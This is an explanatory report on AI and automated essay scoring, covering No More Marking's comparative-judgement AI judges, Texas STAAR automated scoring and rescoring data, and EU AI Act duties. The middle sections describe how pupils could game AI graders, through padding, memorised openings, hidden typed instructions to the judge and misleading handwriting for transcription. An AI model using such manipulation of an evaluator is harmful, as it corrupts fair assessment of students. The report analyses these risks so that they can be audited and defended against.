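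In August 2026, No More Marking described a version for mock exams in which judges first compare pupils' work only with work from the same school. A sample of 20% from every school then goes into a common pool, where judges compare work from different schools. These comparisons link the schools' separate scales. If a school's sample keeps losing in the pool, all its pupils' scores move down.

To build a scale, the company's software estimates each piece's strength from its wins and losses, much as the Bradley-Terry model does for chatbots. No More Marking's *How is a scaled score calculated?* works through an example in which the strengths run from −2.8 to 3.2, with an average of 0, and the school wants scores from 6 to 30. The desired range is 24 and the actual range is 6, so the software multiplies each strength by 4. It then adds 17.2, so the scores run from 6 to 30 and an average piece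 gets 17.2.

An AI judge that must choose the better of two essays can't give every essay the same mark, which removes the simplest cause of bunching, though some may remain. In an assessment of seven- and eight-year-olds, schools with AI judges and schools with human judges both averaged 493 points, but the standard deviation was 39 with AI judges and 46 with human judges. The schools chose which kind of judge to use, so their pupils may also have differed.

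On a relative scale, the best answer to a 40-mark question in the mock exams would get 40 even if it was mediocre. To correct for this, teachers mark a sample with the official mark scheme, without seeing the AI's scores, and the company shifts its scale to fit their marks. In a pilot at 14 schools, each teacher marked the equivalent of six or seven scripts instead of a whole class.

### How often people and AI judges disagree

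No More Marking recommends that people make 10% of the comparisons, though schools can choose a different share. In the year group of 120, that means 120 human comparisons, so people see each piece twice on average.

In one assessment of about 70,000 pieces of writing from 177 secondary schools, teachers chose the better of two pieces 133,983 times. No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports that the AI agreed with 83% of these choices. In half of the disagreements, the two pieces were at most 15 points apart on a scale from about 300 to 700, and in 324 they were more than 80 points apart. In history, where content matters more, agreement was 77%.

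No More Marking says that two people agree about 85% of the time, compared with 83% for the AI. The company explained to a reader that the 83% is how often a teacher chose the piece with the higher final score, on a scale built from all the comparisons, most of them by AI. That score averages about 20 comparisons, which cancels out many individual errors, so a single AI judge would probably agree with a single teacher less often. If the 85% compares individual judges, the two figures are calculated differently and don't show that the AI is almost level with a human judge.

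No More Marking itself reviewed the largest disagreements between human and AI judges. In 2025 it attributed all of them to people, who had pressed the wrong button or marked down bad handwriting. By March 2026 it also acknowledged some AI errors. Its *What to do if you spot an AI error* lists errors with very short answers where the task called for an essay, and transcriptions that improve on what the pupil wrote. Such transcriptions are common enough with the youngest pupils that the company doesn't use AI to judge their work.

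Independent research supports comparative judgement by people, though comparing two essays may not make anyone a better judge. Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, compared it with repeated conventional marking of the same GCSE English essays. They concluded that the number of judgements can explain any advantage it has. Comparisons are quick enough for each essay to get many judgements. The number of judgements could also explain why the AI improved when the company replaced single marks with about 20 comparisons per piece.

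### What the AI judges respond to

In *The black box of AI assessment* (April 2026), Christodoulou and Wheadon, the company's director of education and chief executive, asked whether its AI judges writing by the same qualities as teachers do. They point out that a judge could be perfectly consistent and measure only length. They offer three kinds of evidence that their AI measures more than that: it usually agrees with people, pupils who do well in one assessment tend to do well in the next, and scores rise with age along the curve that earlier research would predict.

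A judge that went mainly by length might pass all three checks. Older children write more, a child who writes a lot in October probably writes a lot in February, and teachers often prefer the longer piece. The 83% agreement is harder to explain by length alone, but the article doesn't report how often choosing the longer piece would match the teachers' choices.

No More Marking could use data it already has to test whether the AI favours longer pieces more than teachers do. It could check whether the AI disagreed with teachers more often than usual when they preferred the shorter piece. It could do the same for rare words and long sentences, which OPRAISE linked to higher AI marks.

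Christodoulou has tried to think of ways to game the AI judges, and writes that she "simply cannot see any systematic way" to do it. She is well informed but has an interest in the answer. The article lists adversarial tests among the company's next steps. When a reader asked about such tests earlier, the company replied that people see every piece twice and would notice anything odd. There is no known independent test of whether pupils can game the company's AI judges.

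### Gaming a rubric and gaming a comparison

In a paired comparison, a pupil can't collect points for separate rubric items, for example by mentioning a counterargument in one sentence. But the AI judges work from criteria, and pupils who know the criteria can still tailor their essays to them. Pupils can also learn from experience which kind of writing wins.

If all pupils pad their essays equally, none of them gains under paired comparison, whereas with a rubric all their marks could go up. Paired comparison therefore protects a school from inflated marks within one assessment, but each pupil still has a reason to pad.

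Tricks that exploit an AI grader's preferences should still work when it compares essays in pairs. The AI judges on chatbot leaderboards compared texts this way and still favoured long answers. Memorised openings may also still work, since the judge sees only two essays at a time.

Handwriting makes some tricks harder, since a pupil can't hide white text on paper and a teacher would probably spot a handwritten instruction to the judge. But a pupil unsure of a spelling could scrawl the word and hope that the transcription corrects it. Typed work can still contain hidden instructions, which would only need to get the judge to choose that piece.

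The human comparisons are better at flagging a suspicious essay than at correcting its score. Suppose a padded essay wins 15 of its 18 AI comparisons and loses both of its human ones. It still wins 75% of the total, compared with 83% without the human comparisons. The two losses could prompt a teacher to look again, but only if they stand out, and a school that leaves all the comparisons to AI would not have them. In the assessment of 70,000 pieces, about 2,300 human choices favored a piece that was more than 45 points lower on the scale. A trick that raised a piece by 40 points, a whole standard deviation, would be easy to miss among them.

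Regulation limits this risk in official exams. *Principles of AI use in marking* notes that the rules of Ofqual, England's exam regulator, forbid using AI alone to decide a student's mark.

Nobody has directly compared how easily the two methods can be gamed. Researchers could take 200 ordinary essays, make a padded copy and a genuinely improved copy of each, and have the same AI model mark them with a rubric and judge them in pairs. Teachers would also need to judge the copies to confirm that padding had made the essays worse. If padding raised scores as much as improvement did under only one method, schools would have a much better reason to choose the other than agreement on honest essays can give. In a second stage, researchers could tell pupils which method will score their next essay and offer a prize for the highest score.

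## Disclosure and human rescoring of the Texas state tests

Unlike England, Texas lets a program alone score most written answers on its state tests, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). The results can affect whether a pupil graduates, and they count toward the state's A–F ratings of schools. The Texas Education Agency publishes a good deal about the program, and schools can ask for a person to rescore an answer.

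### How the engine scores an answer

The agency introduced the program, which it calls the automated scoring engine, in December 2023, after redesigned tests had greatly increased the number of written answers. Each reading test now has two short answers and an essay. The engine predicts the combined score that two human raters would give an essay. Each rater can give up to 3 points for ideas and 2 for language conventions, so the maximum is 10. The engine bases its prediction on features such as spelling, syntax and sentence variety, and on others that represent meaning.

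The scoring engine learned from human scores in two stages. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the Texas Education Agency started with 3,000 answers that had gone through two rounds of human scoring. The agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* explains that Cambium Assessment, the company behind the engine, then retrained it on answers from the April 2024 tests that people had just scored. The retrained engine scored every answer again. The human raters had agreed on most of the retraining answers, so the retraining included fewer borderline cases.

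The spring 2024 reading tests produced about 9.7 million written answers. The engine scored them all, but human scores replaced the engine's on 28.2% of the answers, for the reasons in the table.

| Reason for human scoring | Short answers | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Random check | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| Unusual answer or score | 1.6% | 3.7% |
| Engine's score less likely to match a human's | 16.3% | 16.5% |

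Some answers get a 0 without anyone reading them, including blank answers, essays of eight words or fewer, and essays that copy at least 80% of their text from the reading passage or the question. In spring 2024, about 10% of all essays and about 16% of third-graders' essays got an automatic 0. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), however, had said that the engine flags short and copied answers and that flagged answers go to human scorers.

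These filters block some old tricks. Repeating paragraphs, the best way to fool e-rater in 2001, earns a 0 if the repeats make up most of the answer. Answers full of words missing from the engine's training data go to human scorers, who gave nearly all of them a 0. But a tidy essay padded with stock sentences would probably pass both filters.

### The dispute over zeros

Zeros on the essays rose sharply in December 2023, in the first round of exams that the engine scored. District leaders planned to review the zeros themselves, according to the San Antonio Report.

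The Texas Education Agency pointed to other causes, including the many students who were retaking the exam. In its slides, the agency also said that the redesign changed the essays and their rubrics, which affected scores. The new rubric also makes a total of 0 more likely, because an essay with 0 for ideas automatically gets 0 for conventions.

Figures from the following spring partly support the agency. In every grade, people gave more zeros for ideas than the engine did on essays in the random check. The gap was widest in fifth grade, at 47% against 38%, and was only one percentage point in third grade. But these figures exclude automatic zeros and come from different students and a retrained engine. To settle the dispute about December, people would have to rescore a random sample of the essays that the engine scored zero that month, without knowing the engine's scores. The Texas Education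 Agency sent a letter offering districts more information on certain December essays, which may help schools answer parents' questions but wouldn't settle the dispute.

### What the rescoring figures can establish

*STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that the state received 2,758 requests to rescore written answers on reading exams in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. People do all the rescoring. They raised more than 13,300 scores in 2026, about twice as many as in 2025.

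Requests for rescoring tripled while the number of raised scores only doubled, so the share of requests that led to a higher score fell from roughly 31% to 21%, assuming that all the raised scores came from requests. Districts were apparently sending in more doubtful cases, so the growth in requests is weak evidence that scoring got worse. Allison Matney, director of the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributes the growth to greater awareness of automated scoring and of the right to a review.

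Computers had originally given 58% of the scores that went up after rescoring, and people 42%. These percentages don't show whether computer scores were more likely to go up than human ones, because the computers' share of all the rescoring requests is missing. The table shows how much the comparison depends on that share.

| Engine's share of requests | Engine scores raised | Human scores raised |
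|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 17% |
| 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 72% | 17% | 31% |

In spring 2024, the engine supplied about 72% of all final scores. If the 2026 requests had the same split, human scores went up almost twice as often as the engine's. The agency gives people the borderline answers, on which a second reader is more likely to disagree, so this difference would not prove that people score less carefully.

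Districts also choose which answers to send for rescoring. They pay $50 for each test whose score does not change, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), so they have a reason to pick essays that seem to have been scored too low. Dallas sent more than 5,100 tests, and 34% came back with higher scores. Because Dallas sent tests whose scores it doubted, that rate can't be applied to the rest.

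More than 250 districts and charter networks requested rescoring, and nearly 90% of them had at least one score raised. That share could be high even if rescoring raised few scores overall. If only one test in 100 goes up, a district that sends 250 tests still has a 92% chance of at least one increase.

San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) reports the agency's figure that fewer than 0.5% of all open-ended reading answers had their scores changed in 2026. This figure is also a poor estimate of the error rate. More than 3.2 million students took the tests, and schools asked for a rescore of only about 2% of them, so most wrong scores, if there were any, would have stayed unchanged.

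### The 27,200 students

A separate correction in September 2026 affected about 27,200 students, roughly twice the number of scores raised on request. Menchaca (2026), in *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase*, explains that the correction concerned "text entry" questions, which students answer with a number, a word or a phrase. The correction isn't evidence against the engine, because the engine didn't score any of these answers.

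Content experts found the errors in an annual review of more than 1.6 million exams, and about 1.7% of those exams gained credit. Schools did not have to select answers for rescoring or risk a fee, so the review also covered students whose schools would never have requested it.

### The agency's case and the districts' case

The agency said that scoring the essays by hand would take four to five times as many people, cost another $15 million to $20 million a year and delay the results. The extra cost would be about $5 to $6 for each of the 3.2 million students. The agency hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024.

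Some evidence also supports the engine's accuracy. In the random check, the engine matched the final human score on 87% of short answers, while two human readers matched each other on 85%. Matching the final score was slightly easier, because an expert had settled it wherever two readers disagreed. On essays, the engine and the human raters differed by more than one point on 7% to 13% of the scores for ideas or conventions, depending on the grade, so a district that finds a badly misjudged essay has not necessarily found an unusual case.

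A single point can determine whether a student passes or a school keeps its rating. The Dallas school district estimates that rescoring helped five of its schools get a better grade. In Alpine, a district of about 900 students, 37% of the 79 tests sent for rescoring gained points, according to News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*. Alpine's superintendent, Michelle Rinehart, wondered how many families had received wrong results in earlier years. An agency official replied that scoring written answers always involves some variation and that districts tend to appeal tests whose scores are likely to change.

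Both can be right, because a second reading may change many borderline scores without either reader having made a mistake, and the student who gains a point still benefits. Students whose districts don't request rescoring miss that chance. The agency reduces this inequality by rescoring essays, free and without a request, for students one point short of the next performance level. One district relied on this and used its own requests for students two points short.

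### Why appeals miss gaming

A school has no reason to appeal a score that is too high. Suppose an engine gives 100 essays two points too few and another 100, padded by coached students, two points too many. Even if schools find all the low scores and the agency corrects them, the padded essays keep their extra points. The only errors on record are then scores that were too low, and an agency that relied on those records might make the engine more generous, which could benefit the padded essays again.

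The automatic rescoring is just as one-sided. A student one point below the line gets another reading, but a student barely above it, perhaps because of a lucky score, does not. Some students will therefore move up by chance, and none will move down to balance them.

People who rescore a random sample of essays find errors in both directions. If they read 1,000 of the 10,000 essays, they should find about ten that scored too low and ten that scored too high. Texas already collects such data. Its random check covered about 291,500 essays in spring 2024, and average human and engine scores were close on every question, which makes large, widespread score inflation unlikely that year.

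A trick that few students use may not show up in average scores. If 1% of students gained 2 points out of 6 for ideas, the average would rise by only 0.02 points, or about a hundredth of a standard deviation. To find the trick, auditors would have to look for shared openings, stock phrases or padding in the essays that the engine scored much higher than the human raters did. They would also have to watch for tricks that fool both the engine and the raters.

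Texas's random check is better at detecting gaming than at deterring it. An essay that closely resembles a good one is unlikely to go to a human scorer for any reason other than the random check, so the chance that a person reads it is roughly 9%. A trick that adds two points would still gain the writer about 1.8 points on average, because a writer who is caught loses only the extra points.

Retraining on the randomly checked answers also gives some protection, because the engine can learn to mark down whatever the human raters marked down. This works better for common tricks than for rare ones. The retraining sample had only 2,515 tenth-grade essays, so a trick used by one student in 1,000 would have appeared in two or three of them.

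### What to disclose, and to whom

Testing agencies can disclose anything from the fact that they use a machine to the exact weights in its formula, and each kind of information helps different people.

| Information | Honest writers | People gaming the scorer | Outside checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine gives the score | Little help | Little help | Tells them what to test |
| Rubric | Much help | Little help if the scorer follows it | A standard to check scores against |
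| Sample essays with scores | Much help | Some help, as templates | Examples to check |
| Features and weights | Little help | Much help | Much help |
| Error rates | Little help | Some help if they reveal which essays score too high | Much help |

Texas publishes its rubrics and scoring guides with sample answers. It names the kinds of features the engine uses but not their weights. It also publishes agreement figures by sex, ethnicity, family income and whether students are still learning English. It announced the new method three months before first using it. The Texas Education Agency's *Hybrid Scoring Resources Available* (2024) lists further material the agency posted before the spring tests.

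Publishing the rubric and sample essays helps students most, because students who know only that a machine will score their essays have to guess what earns a high score. Publishing the feature weights is riskier, because people who knew how e-rater worked and tried to fool it often succeeded.

The agency could let independent testers use the engine before each exam, under a confidentiality agreement. They would submit ordinary essays along with padded and improved copies of each, then publish the score differences but not the engine's weights. The agency could also publish the average gap between engine and human scores for essays of different lengths. If the engine scored long essays too high compared with human graders, coaches would learn that padding raises scores, but outsiders could press the agency to fix it.

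### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies systems meant to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. Texas officials stress that their engine differs from generative AI such as ChatGPT because it does not learn from one answer to the next. Such an engine would probably still be covered in Europe, because the Act's definition of AI includes programs that infer from their input how to produce a score. A program that only checks a teacher's finished marks for inconsistencies may not count as high-risk.

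The developer of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, document it, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The developer must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, which go to the school or exam board, not to the students. The system must be protected against inputs designed to cause mistakes, though the Act doesn't specify whether a padded essay counts as such an input.

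A school or exam board that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it performs and tell students that it helps decide their marks. A student significantly affected by such a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act does not require publication of feature weights or a random human audit, but an audit would be a sensible way to monitor the system.

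The Act's ban on most systems that infer students' emotions has applied since 2 February 2025. Under the Act as adopted, the high-risk duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind, so the date that applies to a school or exam board depends on the Act's current text.
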